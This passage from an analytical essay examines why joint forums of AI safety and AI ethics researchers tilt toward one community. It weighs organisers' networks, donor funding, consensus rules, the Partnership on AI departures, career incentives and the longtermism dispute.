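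That student has found friends, a career and an audience without needing a mixed forum. A safety researcher who attends one may already know most of the other safety researchers there. Prize competitions, like the one at the 2022 ML Safety workshop, can attract outsiders, but only to one community.

Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in the same depth, so their work cannot show that the safety community is more closed. Ethics researchers have their own conferences, university departments and allied campaign groups, and someone who spent a year among them might find them similarly closed.

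The study also comes from one side of the dispute. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute and Upturn, according to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The journal issue that carried the study was openly critical of the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from it about how a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish.

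But Transformer, a publication with ties to the safety side, gives much the same description. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that young safety researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also a leading funder of safety research.

### Who the conveners know

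The simplest explanation for why mixed forums leaned toward one community is that organizers invite people they know. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone familiar is much easier than vetting a stranger. Forum organizers have the same incentive when they choose guests. The conveners of the Asilomar, Long Beach and Oxford meetings came from the safety community, and all three meetings drew far more on that community than on people researching biased software.

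The San Francisco project suggests that conveners can counteract this. Its leaders overlapped with Oxford's, but they deliberately recruited beyond their own network.

This explanation doesn't account well for forums where anyone can submit a paper. Safe ML had a prominent fairness researcher among its reviewers but few fairness papers, and the first AIES had several safety researchers among its reviewers but few safety papers.

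### Money

Critics of the safety community often blame its donors. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the ideology of effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared the movement's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that it aimed to direct the production of knowledge in all three. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. The Future of Life Institute's grants to IASEAI and the interviewee's remark about money and presence also fit the funding explanation.

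AIES is the best counterexample, since it moved toward ethics despite having early sponsors from the safety side. Donors' share of AI safety funding has also shrunk, and according to the forum post *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

According to the same post, funding and research are seldom concentrated in the same areas. Interpretability, for example, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That comparison is probably unfair, because AI companies pay for much of this research through salaries, which do not appear in grant totals.

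The Future of Life Institute both paid for forums and chose the guests, so the influence of money is also hard to separate from that of personal networks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis and list its effect on the divide as an open question. A donor with strong views can start a new conference more easily than change an existing one, and the cases here suggest that donors have more influence over which forums exist than over who submits papers to them.

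### What everyone can sign

A group that wants to issue a joint statement has to leave out whatever some members cannot accept. The 90 percent rule at Asilomar and the Partnership's dispute over Google's image-recognition competition both showed this.

A consensus rule might favour safety research. A ban on facial recognition would have hurt some of the Partnership's members, while research on how to control future systems would have hurt none of them. If both proposals need nearly everyone's support, the research is more likely to pass, even if more people care about the ban.

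The need for consensus explains why so many of these forums' documents are mild, but it does not explain well why a forum favours one community. Consensus protects whichever members are present, and it would protect them equally well against a demand from the safety side to stop training more powerful models. The Partnership on AI's best-known report criticised the use of risk scores in courts, a classic ethics subject. Members could agree on it partly because none of them sold COMPAS, a tool that produces such scores.

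The scope that organisers choose beforehand matters more. The Oxford organisers limited their subject to deliberate harm, which excluded most of AI ethics.

### Groups that leave

Access Now, which wanted a ban on biometric surveillance, left the Partnership on AI in 2020, and three better-known rights groups have left since. When such a group leaves, the remaining members are a little less likely to support a strong demand, so similar groups have less reason to stay.

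The evidence for this process is thin. Of the 22 ethics and safety groups that had joined by October 2017, two have closed and three of the other 20 have left, all of them rights groups. But 17 of those 20 were on the ethics side, so if three groups had left at random, there would be about a 60 percent chance that all three came from that side.

Few safety groups replaced the members that left the Partnership, so it did not turn toward safety. The departures may help explain why it now advises companies more often than it opposes them. Researchers can leave a conference without resigning, by submitting their next paper elsewhere.

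### Where researchers get credit

That choice best explains what happened at AIES. Publishing there helps an ethics researcher's career more than a safety researcher's. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time for someone who expects superhuman AI soon. David Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding such venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

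Even a modest difference in incentives can leave one community dominating a conference within a few years, without anyone being excluded. Suppose a hypothetical conference starts with 50 people from each community. Each year 80 percent of the ethics researchers return but only 60 percent of the safety researchers do, and newcomers arrive in the same proportions as the people who returned. The ratio of ethics to safety researchers then grows by a third every year. After five years it is (4/3)^5, or about 4.2 to 1, and 81 percent of the participants come from ethics.

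SoLaR is evidence against giving careers too much weight as an explanation. It had no formal proceedings, so a paper there did little for anyone's CV, but both communities still came. There is also some indirect survey evidence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers rated obstacles to doing research with human participants from 0 to 4, and damage to their careers averaged only 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time. The question did not cover working with the other community.

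One doctoral student who was interviewed was interested in social issues, but had an adviser who wanted higher benchmark scores and artificial general intelligence. The student planned to fit the important questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A student in that position may hesitate to spend a week at a conference the adviser does not value.

### The distraction dispute

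The most visible explanation is the dispute over whether long-term risks distract from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a strong form of longtermism in which a change in the probability of extinction counts for more than, for example, building a hospital today. If a safety researcher believes this, present harms do come second, and an ethics researcher has good reason to doubt that a joint forum will give them equal weight. But a safety researcher need not be a longtermist, since someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years is worried about people who are already alive.

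The dispute is unlikely to be the main cause of the pattern in the table, though it probably kept some people away and makes a joint agenda harder to write. Asilomar and the Oxford workshop leaned toward safety years before the public arguments of 2022 and 2023. Only about 1 percent of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored were confrontational, while the great majority ignored the other field.

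People who do meet may also disagree less than the public argument suggests. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed participants about four risks. They rated biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks than the other two, and technical, social and governance researchers gave similar ratings of severity. Most participants had chosen to attend a conference on both safety and ethics, so they were probably more open-minded than their colleagues. One interviewee thought the main difficulty was that people who wanted to work with experts on the human side of AI did not know how to find them.
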